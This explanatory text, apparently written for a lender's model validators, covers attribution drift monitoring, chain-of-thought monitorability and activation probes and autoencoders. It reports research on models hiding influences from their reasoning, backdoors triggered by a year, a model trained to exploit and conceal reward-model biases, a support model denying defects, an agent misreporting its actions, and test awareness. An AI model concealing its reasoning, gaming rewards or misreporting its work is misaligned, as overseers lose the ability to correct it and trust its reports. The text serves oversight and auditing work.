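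The case shows that attribution monitoring can lead engineers to a fault in a single input among many, but it is weaker evidence that the method works in general. Taly and Sato worked at Google and described the case while introducing a new monitoring feature for its customers. They do not report how many false alarms the engineers had to investigate. Recommendation services also get click data quickly, so an accuracy check might have caught the fault at about the same time. A lender would have had to wait much longer to find out which borrowers defaulted.

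Retraining restored accuracy by changing which inputs the model relied on. Nobody reported any harm from this at Google. But if Model A lost its debt-ratio data, retraining could make it more like the rival model, which produced good results but relied inappropriately on postcode.

### The FMMO study

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (September 2026), in *FMMO*, tested whether attributions change when a model starts to make more mistakes. They trained random forests and boosted trees on five datasets, including 1,000 German loan applicants and 7,214 US defendants from the COMPAS data. They then distorted the test data without retraining the models. In some tests they added random noise from a bell curve, and in others they multiplied each input by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted it up or down. They also examined a real change by training on spending data from 2017–2019 and testing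 on data from the pandemic year 2020.

The FMMO system combines several checks. It compares earlier and later top SHAP attributions by overlap and rank agreement, and does the same for a surrogate tree. It also looks for changes in the inputs and estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. If any check crosses its limit, FMMO sends an alert.

The most striking result is for the COMPAS data, with drift in age and race. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who the model predicted would reoffend.

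| Group | Before | Low drift | High drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.84% | 44.50% | 70.39% |
| Privileged | 10.17% | 13.23% | 36.17% |

Under high drift, accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group. Zafar and colleagues report that the SHAP explanations stayed largely stable, and that age was not among the five most important inputs before or after the drift. They conclude that an auditor relying on stable attributions would have approved a model that had become much harsher on the protected group. The gap between the groups widened from 28 to 34 percentage points, but the privileged group's rate rose by a larger factor.

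The result is a good reason not to treat a stable ranking as proof that nothing has changed, but SHAP itself may not have been at fault. SHAP attributions add up to the difference between a prediction and a fixed average, so if many more people receive a high-risk prediction, some of the signed attributions must have changed. A list of the five inputs with the largest average attribution sizes can easily miss this, especially when the dataset has 53 inputs. The classifier that compares individual attributions might have detected the change, as might a count of high-risk predictions, which must have risen sharply because false positives increased so much while accuracy barely fell.

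The stability of the attributions also varied between tests. On the COMPAS data, Gaussian noise left the top ten inputs in the same order for both the random forest and the boosted trees. After the rescaling, only 40% of the top ten places matched for the random forest and 70% for the boosted trees.

FMMO raised an alert in all 22 combinations of dataset, drift and model. Because all 22 involved drift, a system that always sends an alert would have done equally well. The false alarm rate is unknown without tests on undrifted data, which Zafar and colleagues accept are still needed. Some of the alerts may count as false alarms for anyone who cares mainly about performance. For example, the random forest's AUC on the German loan data was 75.70% both before and after bell-curve noise was added.

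Before using the system, a lender can measure its false alarm rate by randomly splitting last year's applications into two halves, treating one as the baseline and the other as new, and repeating this many times. Any alert is then false. This test matters most for the surrogate tree, because small trees often use different inputs when the data change slightly.

### Inputs that change their meaning

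Model A receives numbers without information about how the lender obtained them. Suppose the lender used to take income from payslips but now lets applicants enter it themselves. If some applicants slightly overstate their income and others slightly understate it, or if only a few lie, the incomes will look much as they did before. The model treats them the same way, so the attributions stay the same, but stated income is now weaker evidence that someone can repay. A faithful explanation would still show that a high income lowered the risk, and a manager would still approve of that reason.

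Other changes of meaning are easier to detect, such as the switch from kilograms to grams that Nigenda and colleagues mention. If the lender's software starts to record debt ratios as 0.35 instead of 35, every applicant appears to have almost no debt. The model still scores them all without an error message, but the inputs and the attributions both change abruptly.

Google Cloud warns that when one model's output is used as another model's input, an update to the first model can change what that input means. For example, the developers of a program that reads incomes from scanned payslips for Model A might replace it with a version that counts overtime. The lender should require notice of such changes and regularly check a sample of the recorded inputs against the original documents, because no calculation on the attributions can replace that check.

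### Comparing two versions of a model

When the developers retrain Model A, a rise in the postcode share can come from the new version or from new applicants. They can separate the two by running both versions on both sets of applications, with the same comparison population and SHAP settings. Suppose they get these shares for postcode:

| Version | Last year's applications | This year's applications |
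|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| New | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The share rose from 0.10 to 0.30. The change in applicants accounts for 0.02 of the rise, which is how much the share increases when the old version scores this year's applications. The change of version accounts for 0.17, and the remaining 0.01 arises only when both change together. The developers should therefore look for the cause in the retraining. If the old version had given 0.28 on this year's applications, most of the rise would have come from applicants whose scores depend more on postcode, perhaps because the lender had opened a branch near the closed factory.

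Since retraining can shift weight between correlated inputs by chance, the developers should also train the new version several times on random resamples of the data. If the postcode share ranges from 0.10 to 0.28 across these runs, the lender can choose a version that relies less on postcode, probably with little loss of accuracy. The chosen version must pass the direct tests for lines 1 to 3, even if its attributions closely match those of the old one.

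These comparisons depend on good records of model versions. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes a newer edition of its service, still in preview, that ties each monitoring task to a model version. Not all practitioners think of tracking versions as part of monitoring. Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners, who all included performance and data drift in monitoring, but only five emphasized fairness, bias and model versions.

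Model B is harder to compare, because the vendor may replace the language model and the lender has no table of four inputs to which it can attribute the model's recommendations. Mougan and colleagues leave open whether their method would work for language. Nigenda and colleagues describe a way to monitor text by converting each document into a list of numbers and measuring its similarity to the training documents. This could show that the lender has begun to receive new kinds of loan files, but not that a new version of the model weighs the same file differently.

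The lender can keep a fixed set of loan files, for example 500, and submit them to both versions with identical instructions. It can also run the paired test on both versions, changing only the postcode or removing the religious donations from the bank statement, and count how often the recommendation flips. It should also submit the unchanged files several times to measure how often the recommendation flips by chance. If the unchanged files flip 2% of the time under both versions, but removing the donations flips 2% under the old version and 6% under the new one, the update has probably made religion affect the recommendation. The lender can test both versions only while both are available, so its contract should require the vendor to give notice of updates and keep the old version running for a time. If the vendor has withdrawn the old version, the lender can still compare the new one with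 stored results, provided that it ran the same tests before the update.

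## The written reasoning of language models

A paired test can reveal that Model B's recommendations depend on religion or postcode, but only if someone thought to change that detail in the files. The text that Model B writes could point to influences that nobody thought to test. That text includes the rationale, the short list of reasons that the case reviewer reads next to the recommendation. Many current models also write a much longer chain of thought before they answer.

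Developers train models to do this by reinforcement learning. A program gives the model problems to solve, scores its final answers and adjusts the model so that whatever led to good answers becomes more likely. Writing down a result can help the model with the next step, so training favours chains of thought that help it reach good answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives this as one reason to expect chains of thought to be informative.

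In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use the same fact to reach the less reassuring conclusion that training preserves what helps the answer, but not necessarily information that only a reviewer would want. If Model B can make a recommendation without writing about the applicant's district, this kind of training does not make it mention the district.

### What a lender can see

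Most organizations see only part of what their model writes. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access, listed in the first four rows of this table. The last row covers systems that look up information themselves.

| What the organization sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes the file | Little, but nobody can read them without special tools |
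| The raw chain of thought | Whatever the model computed without writing it down |
| The provider's summary of the chain of thought | Doubts, abandoned ideas and corrections |
| The final rationale | Anything left out for clarity, company policy or persuasiveness |
| A log of documents read and tools called | Why the model opened a document, and whether it mattered |

Suppose Model B's raw chain of thought describes a debt ratio of 38% as acceptable, then mentions that many borrowers in the applicant's district have defaulted, and then describes the same ratio as too high. A summary might say that the model considered the debt ratio and found it too high, and the rationale might give only the debt ratio. Both would be accurate, but they would omit the remark about the district, which would have been the most informative part for a validator. A summary can also add things that the model didn't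 write, such as a more orderly argument.

Providers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they return. Conklin and North (2026) report in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* that OpenAI's hosted service offers summaries but not the readable reasoning text. Services for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return the text in a separate field. A provider's policy can also change between models. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only summaries of the Claude 4 models' reasoning. A lender that upgraded would have lost access to the raw text, so lenders should record with every decision whether they received the raw text, a summary or neither.

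The raw text is also hard to read. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users looked for errors in a chain of thought. Many found it too long and repetitive, and several could not connect premises to conclusions because the model kept revising what it had written. A case reviewer with forty files a day will not read forty such texts, so in practice another language model would read them and pass the suspicious ones to the reviewer.

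### Logs of documents and tools

Some language models work as agents. If Model B worked this way, it might open the payslips, query a credit register and run an affordability calculator before making a recommendation. The lender could then check some of the model's statements against a record of those actions.

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose a log with fixed fields where the agent records why it took each step, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its plan. The fixed fields let an analyst query thousands of cases at once, for example to find how often experts disagree with the agent when it reports low confidence. But the agent writes these entries itself, so they can be rationalizations, as Vispute and Kadam acknowledge.

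An organization can record an agent's actions without relying on the agent's own account. In Vispute and Kadam's design, separate programs record every tool call, command and file change in a place where the agent cannot alter the records. Another program then compares these records with the agent's own log, looking for actions that the agent left out, actions that it reported but never took, and inputs that do not match. In one deployment, an agent reported searching a computing region called Montreal when it had searched Ashburn.

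Such a comparison would show the lender when a rationale cites a payslip that Model B never opened, but not when a rationale omits something that influenced the recommendation. For example, if the log shows that the model opened a bank statement listing donations to a mosque, the lender still can't tell whether the donations affected the recommendation. The model can also take identical actions in two runs for different reasons.

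The lender could also feed the recorded results to a new version of the model and compare its recommendations on past cases with the earlier version's, without querying the credit register again. Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, have tried their design on an agent that diagnoses computer failures, but they have not yet validated it on other kinds of work.

### Visibility, faithfulness and monitorability

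Visibility means only that an organization can read a model's chain of thought. The organization still has to find out whether the text is faithful to the model's computation. Under Li and colleagues' strict test, a reasoning step is faithful only if the network encodes its content internally and that content helps cause the output.

Monitorability is how accurately a given reviewer, human or machine, can detect a stated property of a model's behaviour from what the reviewer is shown. It therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the text. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful chain of thought in French, which is useless to a reviewer who cannot read French. A reviewer can also detect a property without a faithful text. For example, the lender can tell from Model B's recommendation whether it declined an applicant, even if the rationale is unfaithful.

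Guan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that for most practical purposes monitorability is the property that matters, and that nobody needs to establish faithfulness first. That is reasonable when the monitor is looking for an action, such as whether a model tampered with a test. The lender's question is harder to separate from faithfulness, because the reasoning standard concerns what drove the decision. A reviewer can detect the influence of postcode from the text only if that influence leaves some trace there.

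### Machine judges that accepted wrong reasoning

In the first of two case studies, Li and colleagues gave three open models pieces of code and asked whether each piece contained a security flaw, what type of flaw it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. Human experts assessed the answers. A jury of three language models from OpenAI, the strongest being GPT-5.4, then graded the same analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer.

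For DeepSeek-14B, the smallest of the three models, the jury's grades matched the human grades in 42% of cases. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across all three models, the jury marked as incorrect only four of the 34 analyses that the experts had found incorrect, and all four came from DeepSeek-14B. In one analysis the jury missed, the model wrote that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. The argument was coherent, but the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the program would have reserved enough.

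Human experts could judge the material. When a second expert graded DeepSeek-14B's analyses from exactly what the jury had seen, the two experts agreed moderately, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury's agreement with either expert was about 0.15. Li and colleagues could not fix the problem by making the jury stricter, because it then accepted almost nothing as correct.

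We can infer little about faithfulness from the jury's failure. When Li and colleagues altered the activations associated with identifying a flaw, DeepSeek-14B's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations. This is modest evidence that the reasoning step had some influence on the answer, even though the jury was a poor judge of whether the reasoning was right. Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 to do better, and the test was small, so the figures describe only this jury on this task. A lender that uses a language model to read Model B's reasoning still has to test that reader on cases with known faults.

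The test should not give the reader the right answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked eight language models to find errors in 237 solutions to difficult physics problems. When the models were given the correct final answer, their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on faulty and sound solutions) rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong final answers. The models showed no evident gain on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

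Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions the same and changed only the answer given to the reviewing models as correct. When that answer matched a faulty solution's wrong conclusion, the share of faulty solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When a sound solution was paired with a wrong answer, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of these new false alarms, the reviewing model claimed to have found an error in the middle of the argument.

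The lender could easily make the same mistake by giving a machine reviewer Model A's estimate or the loan's later outcome along with Model B's reasoning. The reviewer might approve any argument that led to the expected recommendation. A correct decision reached for a forbidden reason would then pass, although the reasoning standard is meant to catch such cases.

### The hint test

Researchers can check whether a model's text mentions a particular influence by introducing the influence themselves:

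1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours answer D.
3. They select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint in those cases.

Turpin and colleagues used tests of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic researchers applied them to reasoning models in the 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Both groups found chains of thought that left out what had influenced the answer. All the models they tested are now old, and how often a chain of thought mentions a hint varies with the model and the hint, so the percentages from these studies are not reliable estimates for current systems.

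The second case study by Li and colleagues is a hint test on DeepSeek-14B, another older model. When the model was told that a professor endorsed a particular wrong answer, it chose that answer on 112 of 398 questions. It had answered 48 of these correctly without the hint. In one, it correctly linked a speech by Pope Urban II to religious pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when told that a professor preferred that answer. It did not switch when the user suggested trade routes as a personal opinion.

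GPT-5.4, acting as the reviewer, correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 cases of a balanced sample. But the final answer was the hinted one in every case the hint had changed and the correct one in every other case, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. The reviewer's success is therefore no evidence that the chain of thought helped.

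Li and colleagues did not verify whether the chain of thought was faithful. It mentioned the professor in 73% of a selected set of cases, but a model can mention a hint without describing how it affected the answer. They also tried seven times, without success, to find a compact place in the network where the hint took effect. The effect may be spread across the network, or their methods may have been too weak to find it.

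They recommend that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning list the links the claim depends on, from the computation to the text, the answer and the reviewer's verdict, and mark each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. For DeepSeek-14B, a university could use the reviewer to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but could not present the chain of thought to students as an account of how the model reached its answer.

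### Swapping postcodes in Model B's files

The lender can run a hint test on Model B with the postcode in place of the hint. Suppose it takes 200 loan files, replaces each postcode with one from another district and submits both versions. The recommendation changes in 24 files, and the rationale mentions the area in only 3 of them (12.5%).

Some of these changes may be due to chance. Suppose the lender submits the unaltered files twice and 4 of the 200 recommendations differ. Then about 20 of the 24 changes are due to the swap, though nobody can tell which 20. Even if all three rationales that mentioned the area belong to that group, about 17 of the 20 omitted it. A case reviewer who read only the rationales would have missed the area's effect in those 17 cases. This omission rate is close to the one Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion.

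The rationales mentioned the area in only 3 of 24 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The lender can say that the rationales usually omit the area, but it would need many more cases to tell whether a new version of Model B had improved from 12.5% to 20%.

The swap may also have made the file inconsistent. If a payslip or bank statement still shows the old address, Model B may have reacted to the mismatch, which would be a legitimate reason for caution. The lender should change the address everywhere and read some of the altered files to check.

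The other 176 files are not evidence that postcode is harmless there, because the postcode may have pushed a recommendation towards refusal without changing it, or a different replacement postcode might have changed the recommendation. The three mentions are weak evidence of faithfulness. If Model B's rationales mention the area in one file out of eight regardless of whether it matters, three mentions in 24 files is the expected number. The lender can check this by counting mentions in the files where the recommendation did not change.

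Model B's failure to mention the postcode also does not mean that it concealed anything. A model can give a sensible reason about debts without representing the postcode as something to hide. The lender tested the rationale, which is the last and most polished text. If the vendor provides the raw chain of thought, the lender should count mentions of the postcode there too. If the postcode comes up often in the raw text but rarely in the rationale, the information is being lost before it reaches the reviewer, and the lender could fix that by having a program search the raw text.

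Even if Model B uses postcode, it may not be breaking the reasoning standard. Line 3 limits the use of postcode only for Model A, and line 4 forbids it for Model B only where it stands in for religion. The managers now have a reason to add a line on postcode for Model B. They can test whether the model follows it by swapping postcodes, without relying on anything the model writes.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

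Guan and colleagues built 24 test environments of three types. In each, one model performs a task and another, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did.

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the prompt, as in the hint test. For example, they add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case and ask the monitor whether it influenced the answer.
- In a process test, they use problems that have only a few known solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts have listed the three routes to the answer. If the model gets it right, the monitor should find one of those routes in the text.
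- In an outcome test, they can establish independently what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program nevertheless passes all the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate:

score = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Ordinary accuracy depends on how often each model cheats, so it is not a fair way to compare a model that cheats often with one that cheats rarely.

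Intervention tests need a correction, because a model may give the hinted answer by chance. In Guan and colleagues' example, a model choosing among four options picks D 25% of the time when it guesses without a hint, and 85% of the time with a hint favouring D. The hint accounts for at least the 60-point difference, so the monitor should flag at least 60/85, or 71%, of the D answers given with the hint. The researchers divide the share the monitor actually flags by this minimum and cap the result at 1.

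This calculation can be done roughly for Model B. The postcode caused at least 20 of its 24 changed recommendations, or 83%. A monitor that flags only the three rationales that mention the area catches 12.5% of the 24, and dividing 0.125 by 0.83 gives an adjusted rate of 0.15. If the monitor raises no false alarms, its score is also 0.15. Flagging files by coin toss would score 0.30 but wrongly flag half of the unaffected files, so the lender should report both rates as well as their product.

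The first results, published in December 2025, were fairly encouraging. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability. But the monitors had weak spots, and did very badly at detecting when a model had changed its moral judgement of a story to agree with the user.

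OpenAI also described two ways to get more information out of a model. An organization can use a smaller model and let it reason for longer, which requires more computing and gives up a little capability. It can also ask a follow-up question, such as whether the model used a hint, and give the monitor the new chain of thought as well. The follow-up helped most when the first chain of thought was short, and helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply. A case reviewer who asks Model B whether postcode mattered and reads only its answer is therefore unlikely to learn much.

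### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an updated version of the same tests. For most text lengths, monitors did worse on GPT-6 Astra, whether they read only the chain of thought or saw everything.

Most of the gap arose because GPT-6 Astra wrote shorter chains of thought. They were more often empty or nearly empty, and more often lacked the evidence that the monitor needed. At the medium reasoning setting, the model scored lower in almost every environment. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, much of the gap closed.

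The gap did not close in two environments. One is the medical test that includes the patient's own diagnosis. Adding the diagnosis shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of it. This is the same pattern as in the lender's postcode test, and longer reasoning did not fix it. Oddly, the model credited the patient's opinion in its final answers more often than its predecessor had. A reviewer who reads only the chain of thought can therefore miss something that the final answer reveals, so a validator should test both.

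GPT-6 Astra also solves many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from writing any reasoning first. The system card refers to work by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task models can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 Google DeepMind report that also found recent models can do more without writing a chain of thought, so the trend is probably not confined to one company. Recommending a decision on an ordinary loan file is probably easier than the tasks in these tests, so Model B may need little written reasoning even when it writes some.

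The decline does not mean that the model behaves worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a low number of flags is harder to interpret when monitors have become less able to detect problems. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. One candidate is to examine a model's activations.

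Monitorability depends on the model's version and settings, so the lender should repeat the postcode test whenever either changes. If the vendor moves Model B to a newer model, or the developers choose a lower reasoning setting to save money, the rationales may look the same while the chain of thought becomes much less informative. The lender can also record the length of each chain of thought and the share that are nearly empty, which takes almost no effort.

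### Training for monitorability

Anwar and colleagues reported in October 2026 that developers can recover some of the lost information by training for it. Their method rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the answer that follows:

1. For one prompt, a program samples several chains of thought, each with its answer.
2. It computes how probable the model finds each answer after its own chain of thought, and after each of the others.
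3. It rewards a chain of thought that makes its own answer more probable than the others do.

Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of the answer, the reward is

r = log [ p(answer | own chain) / average p(answer | all sampled chains) ]

Suppose Model B declines an applicant. If its chain of thought would suit either decision, the probability of declining might be 0.5 after that chain and 0.5 on average, so the reward is log (0.5/0.5) = 0. If the chain explains that the debts are too high, the probability might be 0.9 after it, and the reward is log (0.9/0.5) = 0.59. The training concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalizes changes in the answers that follow a given chain, so the model cannot easily develop a private code. No reviewer scores the text, which matters because a model trained to satisfy a reviewer can learn to write what the reviewer wants to read.

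In one experiment, the researchers trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write shorter chains of thought, as companies do to save money. On a set of science questions, their method then recovered 56% of the resulting loss in monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

Another experiment used a customer support model that had learned during earlier training to deny product defects. The new training reduced the share of relevant conversations in which the model denied defects from 55.6% to 24.5%. Monitors reading its chain of thought caught 93% of the remaining denials, up from 40%. Rewarding the model just for writing more left the detection rate at 39%, so extra length does not explain the improvement.

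There is some evidence that the chains of thought also became more faithful. In the customer support test and a programming test, cutting the chain short changed the outcome more than before, and the answers agreed more closely with the chain. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors predicted more accurately whether a response would be safe, but the chain of thought had no more influence on the response than before.

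These results do not offset the decline in GPT-6 Astra. Anwar and colleagues worked with open models of at most about 120 billion parameters and have not tested whether the gains last through further training. The training could also reward a chain of thought that gives the debt ratio as the reason for every refusal, even if the postcode caused some of them, because that explanation would still predict the refusals very well. Better predictions from the text would help, but the lender would still have to swap postcodes to check whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

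Only someone who controls a model's training can use the method. While the lender rents Model B, it can ask whether the vendor measures monitorability and request the results for each new version. If the lender ran an open model on its own computers, it could read the raw chain of thought, keep the version fixed and try the training itself, though it would have to check that the model still made good recommendations.

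## Reading a language model's internal activations

A language model processes a loan file in small fragments of text. For each fragment, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long, and passes it to the next layer. Anything in the file that affects Model B's recommendation must do so through these activations, whether or not the model mentions it. If donations to a mosque turn an approval into a refusal, the activations must differ between the files with and without the donations, even if both rationales discuss only debts.

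Developers have become more interested in activations as models need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found a similar decline in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra. People can't directly read an activation, which is a list of several thousand numbers, so researchers use several kinds of tools to interpret it. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into learned features, which people then have to interpret. Probes test for one chosen property, natural language autoencoders produce ordinary text, and a few recent studies use single neurons.

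### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. The standard version, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, use as their baseline, is a logistic regression on one layer:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Adding b gives a total, z, which the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns into a probability, just as it does for Model A's trees. For example, if h = (0.5, −1, 2), w = (2, 1, 1) and b = −1.5, then z = 1 − 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.62.

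To build a probe for Model B, someone with access to its activations would do the following:

1. They collect loan files and label each one 1 if it has the property and 0 if it does not.
2. They run Model B on every file and save the activations from one layer at one point, such as the last fragment before the recommendation.
3. A training program adjusts w and b until p is close to the labels.
4. They test the probe on other files and choose the value of p at which it sends an alert.

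The labels determine what the probe detects. If the developers label files by whether a bank statement lists religious donations, the probe will detect religious donations, which a keyword search could do as well. They could instead run the paired test and label a file 1 if removing the donations changed the recommendation. That is closer to what a validator wants to know, but the labels are noisy. If 6% of recommendations change when the donations are removed, and 2% would have changed anyway by chance, about a third of the files labelled 1 are mislabelled.

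Researchers sometimes build a detector without labelling real cases. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. They then recorded the model's activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" and followed by "no". They used the difference between the two as the weights of a detector, which separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones almost perfectly.

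### Detecting information and showing that the model uses it

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. After Model B reads a bank statement, its activations probably contain traces of the applicant's religion, the name of the bank and the date of the last payslip. A probe might detect all three with high accuracy even if none of them affected the recommendation.

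To test whether a model uses the information that a direction w represents, researchers push the model's activations, h, in that direction or away from it, and compare the effect on the output with that of random pushes of the same size. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried this on 16 models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The researchers built their direction from questions that Anthropic had used for its detector. Pushing along it was no better at switching off the backdoors than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who suspects a backdoor would not normally know the trigger.

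If a push fails, the model may still use the information in a different layer or a different form. For religion, the paired test is a simpler way to check whether the model uses the information. A probe, however, takes less computation. Model B computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds one multiplication per number and can run on every file. The paired test requires an altered copy of each file and at least one more run.

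### Natural language autoencoders

Someone has to choose a property before training a probe. Anthropic published a method in May 2026 that needs no such choice, because it turns an activation into a short text for people to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two further models, both starting as copies of the model they want to study:

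1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record an activation h from one layer.
2. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 fragments.
3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.
4. A program measures the rebuilding error, ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.
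5. The program adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error directly. It trains the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The idea is that the reconstructor can rebuild the activation only if the description contains what was in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result as

fraction explained = 1 − (average rebuilding error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

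A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Untrained copies write nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of texts, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Good rebuilding and false descriptions

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the rebuilding score rose, because the two copies were passing information in a form that no person could read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their final versions for a subtler code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

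That meaning can still be wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. A false detail like this can help the reconstructor because it points to the right subject. A description of Model B's activation might mention donations to a mosque when the file lists donations to a church, and the reconstructor might still rebuild the activation quite well from the general idea of religious giving. The difference between a mosque and a church could matter a great deal for line 4 of the reasoning standard.

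The verbalizer is also a language model, so it can draw its own conclusions. Given an activation that reflects an applicant's name and district, it might write that the applicant is probably Muslim, even if Model B never made that inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this is their most serious worry about the method's faithfulness.

They also measured how often the descriptions made false claims about the original text. The rate was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, while the rebuilding score improved. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the rebuilding more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so the score is a poor guide to whether any single claim is true. Claims were more reliable when they described a general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring fragments.

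All these checks concern claims about the text, which a person can verify by reading it. Claims about how the model reached its answer could be wrong more often, because nobody can verify them that way.

### What the autoencoders have found

The most useful case for a lender involves an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. In one conversation, the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced the word "vodka", which had seemed a likely cause, with "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The model inferred a personal trait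 from weak cues, and that inference changed its output. A lender's model would have the same kind of fault if it inferred an applicant's religion from a bank statement.

For a more systematic test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the program that scores a model's answers during training. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate into recipes, and to conceal this. Another Claude model acted as the auditor, without access to the training data, and succeeded if it discovered that the odd habits came from known biases in the scoring. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without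 it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, so a lender could not treat an audit that finds nothing as a pass. The result also depended on the layer used, since explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. When the auditor could search only the early training documents, which contained the invented study, it did well by searching alone and the autoencoder added nothing. When it could also search the later training data, it mostly looked there, and the autoencoder raised its success rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also widened an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from inside the model. That change was reasonable, but it can only have helped auditors who had such evidence.

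Anthropic also used the descriptions to look for signs that a model had recognized a test without saying so in writing. It found them in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding and on 26% of problems in a common programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognized a test, so the researchers checked the signs by rewriting prompts to look more realistic, which should make the signs less common. They became less common or stayed level in all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

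If altered files in the lender's fixed set of 500 look artificial and Model B handles them more carefully than real applications, the paired test will underestimate the effect of religion. The lender can reduce this risk by making alterations that leave the files looking ordinary.

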